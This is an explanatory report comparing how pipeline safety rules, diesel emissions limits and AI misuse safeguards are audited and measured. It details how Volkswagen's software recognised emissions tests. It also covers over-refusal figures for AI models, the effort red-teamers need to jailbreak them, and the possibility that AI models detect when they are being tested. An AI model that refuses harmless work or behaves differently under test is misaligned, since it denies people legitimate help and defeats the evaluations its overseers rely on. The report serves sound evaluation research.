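The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates pipelines within the state, audited PG&E's programme in 2005 with PHMSA's help, and again in 2010 using PHMSA's inspection protocol. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to the Secretary of Transportation found that the audits had missed almost all the problems uncovered by NTSB's investigation, although many "should have been easy to detect".

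Only one item in the federal protocol dealt with whether an operator's data were complete and accurate, and it required inspectors to verify that the operator had checked them. A commission engineer testified that auditors had checked some entries in PG&E's pipe database at random and confirmed that the company used cautious values where data were unknown. The second check would not have helped with the San Bruno pipe, because PG&E had recorded the wrong pipe type instead of listing it as unknown. The regulations also set no deadline for correcting bad data, so the mistake could stay in the database indefinitely.

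The 2005 audit found that PG&E had no process for deciding whether to install automatic or remotely controlled shut-off valves. PG&E responded in June 2006 with a memorandum concluding that such valves would do little or nothing for safety. The commission apparently never assessed the reasoning. The memorandum's conclusion had some support, since several studies have found that most casualties and damage occur in the first few minutes after a rupture. But it did not directly discuss any of the factors that the regulation required operators to consider. A PG&E manager later acknowledged that remotely controlled valves could have cut the time needed to isolate the San Bruno break by about an hour.

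State and federal officials told the investigators that rules like this are hard to oversee because there is no "one-size-fits-all" standard to measure performance against. An inspector has to decide whether a company's technical justification is good enough, and the company's engineers usually know the system much better than the inspector does.

PHMSA was also supposed to check the California regulator. In the years before the explosion, it scored the commission's pipeline safety programme in the mid- to high 90s, which the NTSB called "a superior, if not outstanding, score". PHMSA had seen the commission's work first-hand when it took part in the 2005 audit. The high scores show how an error can pass through several layers of oversight when each layer relies on documents from the one below.

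The NTSB concluded that both agencies' audits focused on verifying paper records and plans. The audits gathered little information on how companies carried out their programmes or whether the companies were finding and fixing problems. An auditor checking results would read the plan and also pick some stretches of pipe, then ask what the company had found there, how it knew the type of pipe, and what it had done about earlier leaks.

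### The measures that investigators proposed

To make such audits possible, the NTSB wanted operators to produce numbers that auditors could compare over time. It suggested counting incidents per mile of pipeline or per 1,000 customers, incidents from internal defects per mile, and the share of a line's incidents that occur in one place. It also proposed recording how many missing, incomplete or wrong database entries an operator had corrected, its response time in minutes to leaks and ruptures, and the number of replies per thousand safety postcards or surveys sent to the public.

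Some of these measures are more useful than others. Response time is easy to measure and closely tied to the harm. The number of corrected database entries is ambiguous, because a high figure may come from a diligent company or from a very bad database, and the count leaves out errors that nobody has found. The postcard measure shows whether people answer their mail, which is weak evidence of whether they would recognise a gas leak.

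Incident rates are meaningful only for large operators. Between 2004 and 2013 the industry averaged 0.19 significant incidents per 1,000 miles a year, counting those that killed or hospitalized someone or whose costs exceeded a threshold. A company with 1,000 miles of pipe and an average incident rate would have about a 39% chance of going five years without a significant incident. A company of the same size with twice that rate would have about a 15% chance, so five years without an incident would not distinguish the two well. According to the Transportation Research Board, only about two dozen companies own more than 1,000 miles of gas transmission pipeline, although they account for 80% of the mileage.

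The investigators also asked the Transportation Secretary for an audit of PHMSA's oversight that would consider whether operators should have performance goals. If those goals had carried consequences, part of the regime would have become the outcome-based standard that its label suggested.

### Incident trends after ten years

By 2015 every pipeline covered by the rule should have had at least one inspection, and the NTSB studied whether the rule had made them safer. Its staff analysed incident reports from 1994 to 2013, looking more closely at those from 2010 to 2013, which were more detailed. They also interviewed seven pipeline operators, inspectors from all five PHMSA regions and regulators in five states, and used a voluntary survey of state inspectors.

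The NTSB found no evidence that incidents in high consequence areas had become less common overall. Across all gas transmission pipelines, the rate of significant incidents averaged 0.13 per 1,000 miles a year in the decade before the rule and 0.19 in the decade after. The rate had been rising before 2004 and then levelled off. The levelling may not be due to the rule, because most of this mileage was outside the areas where the rule applied, and price changes may also have affected which accidents counted as significant.

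PHMSA began publishing the mileage of pipe in high consequence areas only in 2010, six years after the rule took effect, so nobody could calculate an incident rate for the covered pipes before the rule and compare it with the rate afterward.

From 2010 to 2013, pipes in high consequence areas had 0.53 reported incidents per 1,000 miles a year, compared with 0.30 for other pipes. A rupture is more likely to injure someone or damage property in a town than in a field, so more of the accidents in towns are serious enough to report, and the higher rate is not evidence that the rule made these pipes more dangerous. The annual totals in high consequence areas were 6, 10, 14 and 12, and the NTSB concluded that incidents from causes other than corrosion and failed pipe or welds had increased. But reporting criteria changed in 2011, and even if the underlying rate were constant, annual totals would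 vary at least this much about a third of the time.

The study's most favourable finding was that the rule had kept failures from corrosion and from defective pipe or welds low. These failures, which inspections can best prevent, made up 12% of incidents in high consequence areas and 28% elsewhere. The shares exaggerate the difference because pipes in high consequence areas had more incidents of other kinds per mile. The rate of corrosion and defect failures per mile was only about a quarter lower there, based on five incidents. At the rate seen elsewhere there would have been about seven, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a third of the time, so the data are consistent with a real benefit but do not establish one.

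The inspection histories of individual pipes are more informative. Operators had to report them for a slightly different group of five incidents in high consequence areas. Corrosion caused two of these incidents, failed pipe or welds caused two, and earlier digging damage caused one. Operators had used direct assessment on four of the five pipes. In three of those four cases, they had inspected as required, but the cause was something other than corrosion and the method could not have detected it. The NTSB recommended that PHMSA stop allowing direct assessment as the only inspection method.

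Two other accidents showed how an early mistake could undermine the rest of the process. In 2009 a pipeline ruptured near Palm City, Florida, on a stretch that the operator had left out of its programme. A later review found that the stretch should have been included because a high school was nearby. The operator had run an inspection device through the pipe in 2004, but chose one that could not reliably detect lengthwise cracks, because the operator had rated such cracks unlikely in its risk model. In 2012 corrosion burst a pipeline at Sissonville, West Virginia, outside any high consequence area. The operator had found and repaired corrosion on two adjacent pipelines but did not apply what it had learned to the one that burst.

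### Models that inspectors could not judge

PHMSA's inspection protocol for state inspectors was 132 pages long. One inspector told the NTSB it was "very good and comprehensive", while another called it "basically a paper audit" without field observations. Inspectors rated threat identification as the hardest part of a programme to check, followed by risk assessment. Several said they lacked the expertise or authority to challenge a company's risk model, which might contain hundreds of factors, each with its own scale and weight.

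None of the models in the study reported the uncertainty in its results, so a company could not tell whether a pipe ranked tenth was riskier than one ranked fiftieth. One operator ranked whole high consequence areas by the average risk along their length, which could hide a short, risky segment. Its areas averaged about 3,550 feet long, and most of the segments within them were shorter than 50 feet. A piece of pipe as long as the one thrown from the ground at San Bruno would make up less than 1% of an average area's length. Even if it were ten times as risky as the rest, it would raise the area's average risk by only about 7%.

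The audits did find faults in operators' risk analyses. In the first round of federal inspections, inspectors cited 56% of programmes for failing to consider properly how threats can combine, such as when corrosion weakens a pipe that an excavator has already dented. They found that 30% had dismissed a threat without adequate justification. But nobody could tell how often such faults led to accidents, because PHMSA's incident form did not require operators to report whether they had identified the cause as a threat beforehand. Requiring this would have begun to show whether the risk analyses predicted the causes of accidents.

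PHMSA had already recommended a better kind of audit in 2013, in which inspectors ask "drill-down" questions. For example, an inspector could ask the operator to call up a sample of pipe segments on a map and show that it had drawn the high consequence areas correctly. Of 22 state inspectors who answered the survey, only 3 said their programme had a standard set of such questions.

### The department reviews its own rule

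The Transportation Department published its evaluation of integrity management in April 2016. The NTSB had asked for an audit of PHMSA, and the department assigned it to a senior member of PHMSA's own staff. The findings were still critical. The review found the industry's risk models generally inadequate and concluded that PHMSA needed more information to judge how well the programmes worked. PHMSA's summary of the review, *Pipeline Integrity Management*, acknowledges that compliance is harder to determine objectively than under a fixed set of rules, and that some operators may adopt the principles without the substance.

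According to the Transportation Research Board, the full report went further and found no clear evidence of the safety gains that the government had expected from the rule, particularly for gas transmission. It attributed the improvements that had occurred to other regulations, above all requirements for damage prevention programmes, which aim to stop people from digging into pipes. The board's committee did not check these statistics and noted that they came with many qualifications.

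PHMSA nevertheless defended integrity management as a flexible but rigorous approach that could continue to improve safety. It responded with more detailed rules, better data collection and guidance on risk models. The summary includes no measured reduction in accidents to support PHMSA's view, but this does not show that the rule failed.

### Why a regulator might keep such a rule

The best defence of management-based rules comes from the Transportation Research Board committee, which argued that disasters are too rare to serve as a measure. In the 20 years that the NTSB examined, only 2000 and 2010 had ten or more deaths from gas transmission accidents. If disasters on this scale happen once a decade on average and a new rule halves the rate, the chance of a decade without one rises from 37% to 61%. A decade with or without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence of whether the rule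 worked. By the rule of three, the country would need about 30 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one per decade, and a single company would need far longer.

Precursors, such as small leaks, near misses and defects found during inspections, occur often enough to be counted. The committee favoured using them for monitoring but not as legal limits.

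Defects found per mile illustrate the difficulty. The number may rise because pipes are deteriorating or because the operator has started looking properly. In-line inspection finds more defects per mile than any other method. If a regulator fined operators for every defect above some limit, operators would have a reason to use direct assessment instead, which would improve the figures without improving the pipes. The same numbers are valuable when operators aren't penalized for high ones. PG&E's earlier seam cracks were a precursor of this kind, and a good auditor could have asked why they had no effect on the company's risk assessment.

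Legal risk also discourages companies from sharing precursor data. Operators have reportedly withheld safety information from regulators and one another because they feared liability. In 2016 Congress ordered the creation of a working group on voluntary sharing.

The committee's argument depends on the regulator being able to audit compliance with such rules and companies being able to carry them out, a condition the United States often failed to meet. According to the Transportation Research Board, British and Norwegian offshore regulators have relatively large staffs for fewer than 500 installations, and British inspectors spend days on a platform talking to workers and watching them work. Canada's federal energy regulator needs nearly a year to audit one pipeline company's management programmes with its existing staff.

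American state inspectors spend on average about three days preparing for an integrity management inspection and eight days conducting it, and some work alone. In 2014 the country had 99 federal and 376 state pipeline inspectors, who also had many other inspections to do. When PHMSA extended integrity management to local gas distribution systems, it gave state inspectors an 11-page form for checking that the required documents existed. Small utilities with a handful of technicians could hardly have coped with the full version, but inspectors who only check that documents exist are even less likely to detect a wrong entry in a database.

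San Bruno therefore counts more heavily against the way regulators audited the rule than against management-based regulation itself. It also suggests keeping a few prescriptive tests as a backstop, because a pressure test can reveal a bad weld even if the database lists none.

Even after these reforms, it was unclear how to tell whether the rules worked. PHMSA proposed overhauling its rules for hazardous liquid pipelines, which carry oil and fuel, in 2015 and finished in 2019. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that PHMSA still lacked performance measures for judging the effect of the 2019 rule. The NTSB had called for better measures in 2011.

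## Diesel emissions limits and the Volkswagen test cheating

Unlike American pipeline regulators, who had no numerical standard for pipeline safety, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a numerical limit on diesel car emissions, a standard test and its own laboratory. For almost seven years, Volkswagen still sold cars that broke the limit. Their software kept the pollution controls fully on during EPA's test and weakened them on the road.

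### The limit and the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and to airborne particles that damage health. The limit for Volkswagen's cars was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometre. The company could choose how to meet it.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes the emissions test. Technicians put the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver then follows a fixed pattern of speeds while technicians collect the exhaust in bags. The main pattern imitates an 11-mile city trip that takes about 31 minutes. EPA later added four more patterns, for highway driving, hard acceleration, hot days with the air conditioning on, and cold weather.

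The fixed pattern makes results comparable and lets an outsider repeat them. It also tells the manufacturer exactly how EPA will drive the car.

Manufacturers ran the tests themselves, and EPA repeated some of them. Manufacturers also had to disclose any feature that adjusts the pollution controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Such a feature is an illegal "defeat device" if it weakens the controls in normal driving, with a few exceptions, such as when it protects the engine from damage. The definition does not require intent. According to the Inspector General, a defeat device can result from poor design or from engineers misunderstanding how parts of the engine interact.

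### How the software recognised a test

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed how Volkswagen cheated the emissions tests, using the engine software and technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. The relevant function had the innocuous name "acoustic condition".

When the car started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within ranges normal for both tests and ordinary trips. It then tracked the distance the car had travelled over time. For each test pattern, it stored two curves showing the minimum and maximum distance a car following that pattern could have covered by each moment. The engine remained in its clean mode as long as the distance stayed between the curves for at least one pattern. Once the distance was outside the curves for every pattern, the software switched to the settings for normal driving.

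Starting in 2009, some versions of the software also checked the steering wheel, which drivers don't need to turn during a dynamometer test. For three of the ten stored patterns, the software ruled out a test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for about a second.

Volkswagen only had to make sure that its software did not classify an emissions test as ordinary driving. If the software classified an ordinary trip as a test, the car kept its emissions low for longer, so the detection did not need to be accurate in those cases.

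Volkswagen could benefit from the dirtier settings because every way of controlling NOx had a drawback. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the company had to meet a 120,000-mile standard. A "lean NOx trap", which stores NOx in a catalyst, fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine must burn extra fuel to clear it. The other main method is to inject urea into the exhaust, which requires someone to refill the urea tank.

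Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the code and that Volkswagen had enabled it. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. Their automated search flagged potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 software images. Many of the images came from Volkswagen's repair portal, so this share does not indicate how common such devices were across the industry.

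### Three cars on the road

European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the European NOx limits on certain road routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, then hired West Virginia University to test diesel cars in the United States. The award was about $69,000, according to slides from West Virginia University (2019).

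*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports exhaust measurements taken with portable instruments from three cars on five California routes, which covered highways, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the official city test in a California government laboratory. The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two cars with the highest emissions were Volkswagens.

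| Car | NOx control | Laboratory result (limit about 0.04 g/km) | Road emissions compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | Lean NOx trap | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times |
| Second Volkswagen | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times |
| Third car | Urea injection | Not part of the laboratory comparison | At or below the limit on most routes, about 10 times on the mountain road |

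The first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. A broken part was unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers had scanned all three cars for fault codes and found none. Cold starts could not explain the gap either, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less.

The researchers also drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. This made the cause harder to identify, since a car with weak pollution controls might also do well on easy roads and badly on hills. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

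California's air regulator and EPA pursued the discrepancy. On 18 September 2015, 16 months after the university's report, EPA accused Volkswagen of installing a defeat device that let cars emit up to 40 times the permitted NOx. In November it made a similar accusation about larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit.

Volkswagen admitted installing the software in 580,000 American vehicles (Shepardson, *EPA watchdog to review emissions testing checks after VW case*). By January 2017, the federal case had led to $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties, or about $7,400 per vehicle, and the indictment of six executives and employees. The company also faced a separate $14.7 billion judgment.

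### The truck engines of the 1990s

Makers of heavy-duty truck engines had done something similar almost twenty years earlier. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *United States v. Caterpillar, Inc.* sets out EPA's allegations. Between 1987 and 1998, several companies sold engines whose computers changed the timing of fuel injection during highway driving. This saved fuel but raised NOx to two or three times the limit. The timing did not change during EPA's laboratory test, so the test did not detect the extra NOx.

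In 1998 the companies agreed to pay $83 million, then the largest settlement EPA had obtained in an enforcement case. They could keep selling the old engines until October 2002, when new engines had to meet a stricter limit 15 months earlier than the law otherwise required. Coglianese and Nash estimate in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess pollution came to more than a million tons of NOx and may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

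Their longer study, *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017), attributes the two scandals to the same incentive. To comply with an emissions limit, a company in practice has to pass a test. If a cleaner engine burns more fuel, the company does best by designing the engine to run cleanly under test conditions and save fuel everywhere else. It then gets its certificate and a product that customers prefer.

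Figures in the court opinion show how strong the incentive was. The engines were emitting about 6.0 grams of NOx per unit of work, against a limit of 4.0. EPA estimated that getting from 6.0 to the new limit of 2.5 would raise fuel consumption by 2.5%, costing the owner $3,620 over the truck's life. A company that cleans up its engines when its rivals don't can lose customers to them. Cummins, an engine maker that expected to meet the deadline, told the court that giving its rivals extra time would put it at a severe competitive disadvantage.

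The engine makers argued that EPA's regulations did not clearly prohibit their timing strategies, and they settled without admitting liability. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking says they met the limit on EPA's test and optimised for fuel and performance elsewhere. The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the agency, says EPA had approved the electronic controls.

No court decided who was right. Since 1972, EPA had refused to certify vehicles with defeat devices, and the ban covered normal driving, so passing the test could not have been a complete defence. The companies still had an argument about what the rules allowed, but Volkswagen did not, because its stored curves served only to identify a test.

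### Why EPA missed Volkswagen

EPA gave the Inspector General three reasons for not catching Volkswagen sooner. Diesel cars were such a small part of the market that they did not seem to merit special attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and EPA checked cars only with the standard tests. Outside experts agreed that there had been no clear warning sign and had assumed that the threat of heavy penalties would deter fraud.

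Coglianese and Nash think EPA could readily have anticipated the scandal, and they have the stronger case. The truck settlement had shown that an engine could behave differently outside the test. In 2005 EPA began requiring truck engine makers to test vehicles in use with portable instruments, so the method was available before the first of these Volkswagens went on sale as 2009 models. Roadside sensors in Colorado had also recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the university's study, but nobody noticed until later. EPA had also cited Volkswagen in 1974 for failing to disclose two devices that altered emission controls on about 25,000 cars.

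### Spot checks and road tests

After the scandal, EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions that a driver could reasonably encounter. In what EPA calls "special testing", technicians vary the standard driving patterns, use new ones, or drive the car on the road with portable instruments. EPA still uses the fixed tests to decide whether a car meets the limit, and uses the unpredictable ones to look for defeat devices. This is fairer than failing a car on a test that its maker has never seen. A similar approach may help with AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

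In January 2017 EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 trucks, after the new screening identified it. The Inspector General concluded that special testing works but that EPA had no comprehensive way to measure whether its compliance programme was succeeding. The number of compliance staff had also stayed flat while applications increased.

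In-use surveillance tests cars that people already own to check whether their pollution controls last. Since 2004 manufacturers have had to test such cars at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and EPA tests some itself. These tests can reveal a catalyst that wears out early. But if they repeat the same fixed pattern, software like Volkswagen's will recognise it again.

EPA also audits the dynamometer settings that manufacturers supply. If a company understates the resistance a car meets on the road, the engine works less hard on the rollers and appears cleaner. One round of these audits led to a $100 million penalty.

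Road tests are less consistent than laboratory tests because traffic, weather and hills vary and portable instruments are less precise. Regulators therefore allow a margin above the laboratory limit. The European Union added a road test to its approval process for new car models in September 2017, and at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx. For American trucks, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* explains that the rules multiply the laboratory limit by one factor and then add an allowance for instrument error. For example, with a limit of 0.20 grams, a multiplier of 1.5 and an allowance of 0.15 grams, a truck could emit 0.45 grams on the road, more than twice the laboratory limit, and still pass.

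The rules may also leave out some kinds of driving. ICCT's *Current state of NOx emissions from in-use heavy-duty diesel vehicles* calls the American road test for trucks inadequate, especially at low speeds. Urea systems need hot exhaust to work well, and a truck moving slowly through a city may not produce it. A manufacturer could pass a road test of mostly highway driving and still sell trucks that pollute heavily in cities, where most people live.

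There is more evidence that these remedies caught violations than that they reduced pollution. In roadside measurements from 2015 to 2023, Ford F-250 and F-350 pickups from model years 2010 to 2019 emitted 3 to 10 times the NOx limit, according to the FIA Foundation's summary, *Ford diesel pickup trucks are the highest NOx emitter of its kind*. Some of these trucks went on sale after EPA introduced special testing. The measurements do not show that Ford used a defeat device, because a roadside sensor measures each truck only for a moment, while the limit applies to an average over a whole test.

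*A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compares EPA's forecasts for its 2007 truck rules with what had happened by 2022, and finds that the agency underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. The study updates EPA's model with actual vehicle sales, scrappage, certification results and use. These inputs don't include measurements of exhaust on the road, so the true error could be larger.

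### Cheating and optimising for the test

Coglianese distinguishes fraud from "teaching to the test", in which a company meets the letter of a standard at the expense of its purpose. Most of the gap between laboratory and road emissions may not involve fraud. The Inspector General notes that the gap tends to widen over time as manufacturers tune their vehicles to the standard tests. An engineer can improve a car's results on an 11-mile city trip without writing code to detect the test.

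A high reading on the road does not by itself show whether a car is cheating or just has weak emissions controls. The third car in the West Virginia study did well on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road, perhaps because its controls could not handle steep climbs. A better check is to repeat the laboratory test with a change that should make little difference to the engine, such as rearranging the pattern of speeds or turning the steering wheel. If NOx jumps, the likely explanation is software that recognises the test.

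To counter deliberate cheating, a regulator needs unpredictable tests, access to the software and penalties that outweigh the gain. Contag and colleagues showed that searching the code can detect a defeat device, although their tool looked for one whose structure they already knew. Penalties do little to stop manufacturers from optimising their cars for the test, because this may break no rule. To address that, the regulator needs to make the test more like real driving, with more low-speed and uphill driving and smaller margins, and revise it as manufacturers adapt.

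Manufacturers still face a conflict between making engines clean and making them cheap, even after the test is revised. EPA adopted stricter NOx standards for heavy trucks in 2023, to take effect with the 2027 model year. In July 2026 it proposed amending them and letting manufacturers pay penalties to sell engines that exceed the limit. Eight environmental groups oppose the plan in comments published by NRDC (2026), arguing that it would deeply undermine the reductions the standards were meant to achieve.

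## How the effectiveness of AI misuse safeguards is measured

AI misuse safeguards have no agreed unit of effectiveness comparable to the grams of nitrogen oxides used in regulating diesel engines. Developers may report the share of harmful requests their systems block, the effort experts needed to get around the safeguards, or how much a model helped beginners with laboratory work, but there is no accepted way to convert one of these measures into another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

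Biological misuse is a good test case because some developers now accept that their models could be dangerous without safeguards. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises the companies' own ratings. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level but found it had reached a lower "alert" threshold, and added precautionary safeguards.

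### Four layers of protection

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can put several barriers between a user and a dangerous answer. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a set of barriers they expect leading companies to use.

| Layer | How it works | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Stop direct requests from people with no special skill |
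| Input and output filters | Separate AI models, called classifiers, check each request and each answer and block those they judge harmful | Catch what the model would have answered |
| Account checks | The developer verifies who its users are | Make it hard for banned users to return under another name |
| Monitoring and response | The developer logs suspicious requests, suspends accounts, reports serious cases to the authorities and repairs weaknesses | Interrupt long projects, and close gaps before many people use them |

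Monitoring is promising against biological weapons because they take time to make. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI research suggesting that an attacker would probably have to keep asking questions for weeks or months. If so, the developer would have many chances to notice.

Students and scientists also ask many of the questions that would help an attacker. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a compromise for topics such as virology and genetic engineering: the model explains the science in general terms but withholds step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems. A filter that processes only the text can't identify who is asking. Account checks can help, and they let a developer give vetted researchers more help than the public.

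Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists this as an option but does not say which combination of safeguards works best, because measuring how well safeguards withstand new kinds of attack is still a research problem.

### Block rates on a fixed set of prompts

The simplest measure is the block rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that the system refuses. For *BioTIER*, fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse when they come from the general public, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The researchers gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for.

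Block rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 2 July 2026, the researchers repeated the test on four leading models they had first tested in May.

| Model | Block rate in May | Block rate in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Block rates for three of the four services changed by 12 points or more within weeks, though the services kept the same names. As Gemini's block rate improved, the share of its refusals that came from a filter outside the model rose from zero in May to nearly all in July. A block rate therefore describes a service only as it was on the day it was tested. Kingspan's customers faced a similar problem when the company changed its foam but kept using the old test report.

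An average can also hide a specific weakness, because a developer could report a block rate of 95% even if its model answered almost every harmful prompt on one theme. Marshall and colleagues found that a single theme, which they keep anonymous for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the harmful prompts that the four best models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme, so the weakness was not limited to one company.

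The larger limitation is that the *BioTIER* prompts are plain questions, each asked once in a fresh conversation, so they don't test what happens when an attacker rewords a refused request. Suppose a system blocks 98% of harmful requests, and every rewording has an independent 2% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 versions has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked requests, that chance falls to 18%. Real rewordings are not independent, and a skilled attacker's chances improve as they learn, but the same block rate clearly gives more protection with monitoring than without it.

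A block rate also does not measure harm. The graders checked whether an answer supplied the requested information, not whether it was accurate or complete enough to be useful. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a limit on access to information, not as an estimate of how much real attackers would benefit.

### The cost of blocking too much

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest block rate, answered only 76.3%, a false-positive rate of nearly 24%. Ordinary biologists would see fewer wrong refusals, because 10 of the 24 harmless themes were deliberately chosen to be close to dangerous ones, and the refusals clustered in those themes. A model can also improve its block rate without refusing many more harmless prompts. Gemini's block rate rose by 28 points between May and July, while the share of harmless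 prompts it answered barely changed.

False positives also weaken the safeguards that depend on human review. Suppose a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and that 100 of every ten million biology questions are dangerous. For every ten million questions, the filter will flag 95 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 false alarms for each real case. Staff can't investigate every flag carefully, so the developer has to look for repeated flags on one account or raise the threshold for flagging a request, which lets more dangerous requests through.

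The overall false-positive rate doesn't show which users are affected. A rate of 0.5% across all conversations could mean that hardly anyone notices the filter, or that virologists can't use the model for their daily work. A developer that publishes only the overall rate leaves out information scientists need.

### How much effort it takes to get through

Measuring how long experts need to get past the safeguards comes closer to what an attacker faces. The developer hires skilled red-teamers and records how long they take to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests. The most important result is whether they find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets around the safeguards for almost any question. Clymer and colleagues suggest plotting the number of requests each tester gets answered against the time spent, and grading every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as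 the unprotected model's answer. The grading matters because a jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse.

Safeguards can also be measured by how much money, rather than time, it takes to defeat them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) found that this cost varied more than a hundredfold across leading models. The paper proposes a minimum standard that would require every frontier model to resist a defined set of widely available attack methods, but acknowledges that passing would not prove a model secure.

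If red-teamers fail to break a safeguard, the test gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to break it. Suppose they work for 3,000 hours without finding a universal method, and the chance of finding one is the same every hour. The 3/*n* bound then implies that finding one takes at least about 1,000 hours on average, which would discourage most individuals. But if the true average is 1,000 hours, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand users who each spend an hour will succeed. That user may be a hobbyist with no interest in weapons who posts the method online, so expert effort measures only how much work the first person has to do.

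A bug bounty pays outsiders who report working methods of bypassing the safeguards. It draws on more people and more ideas than a hired team, but its results are harder to interpret because the developer may not know how many people tried or for how long. Fewer reports may mean that the safeguards have improved or that participants have lost interest. People who intend to use or sell a method also have little reason to report it.

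If a large, well-advertised reward goes unclaimed for months, a universal method is probably either expensive to find or worth more to other buyers. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer also monitor black markets and buy any method that sells for less than a novice attacker might pay. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and under $30,000 to spend.

### Whether a model helps a novice

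The measure closest to the harm is a controlled trial of whether a model makes people better at the tasks that misuse would require. Marshall and colleagues describe one in which researchers randomly assigned novices to do virology-related laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The trial found no statistically significant benefit overall, but it found signs of a benefit on some individual tasks.

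The trial gives only weak reassurance, because few people in either group finished the whole workflow. When success is rare, even a large effect is hard to detect. If 5% of unaided novices would finish and a model doubled this to 10%, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Such studies are also slow, so the models tested are out of date by the time the results appear. Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to attempt the actual harmful task.

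A trial can measure the danger of a model by comparing a group without the model to a group with an unprotected version. Measuring the safeguards requires a third group that uses the protected version. Suppose 2% of novices succeed without a model, 12% with the unprotected model and 3% with the protected one. The safeguards have then cut the added risk from ten percentage points to one, a 90% reduction. That figure would be close to safeguard efficacy in the strict sense, at least for novices who make no effort to get around the safeguards. But detecting a difference between 2% and 3% would take thousands of volunteers.

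### What developers publish

According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. Marshall and colleagues measured 95% for Claude Opus 4.8. The three-point difference means little unless both models were tested with the same prompts and graders, because an easy set of prompts can raise the refusal rate by far more than that.

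Developers rarely publish enough to settle such questions. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, list what is typically missing. Developers report refusal rates without publishing the prompts or the graders' instructions. They almost never publish the protocol for red-teaming weapons risks or explain the threshold. They also don't adequately disclose how much their training data overlap with their tests, so a high score may partly reflect practice on the same questions. The paper cites earlier research that found differences in reported attack success often come from how researchers measured it rather than from the attacks themselves.

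Companies have also differed in how much they disclose. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay comparing four developers, says OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse were robust, though not a complete argument. It found almost no information about safeguards in Google DeepMind's report. xAI said it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were.

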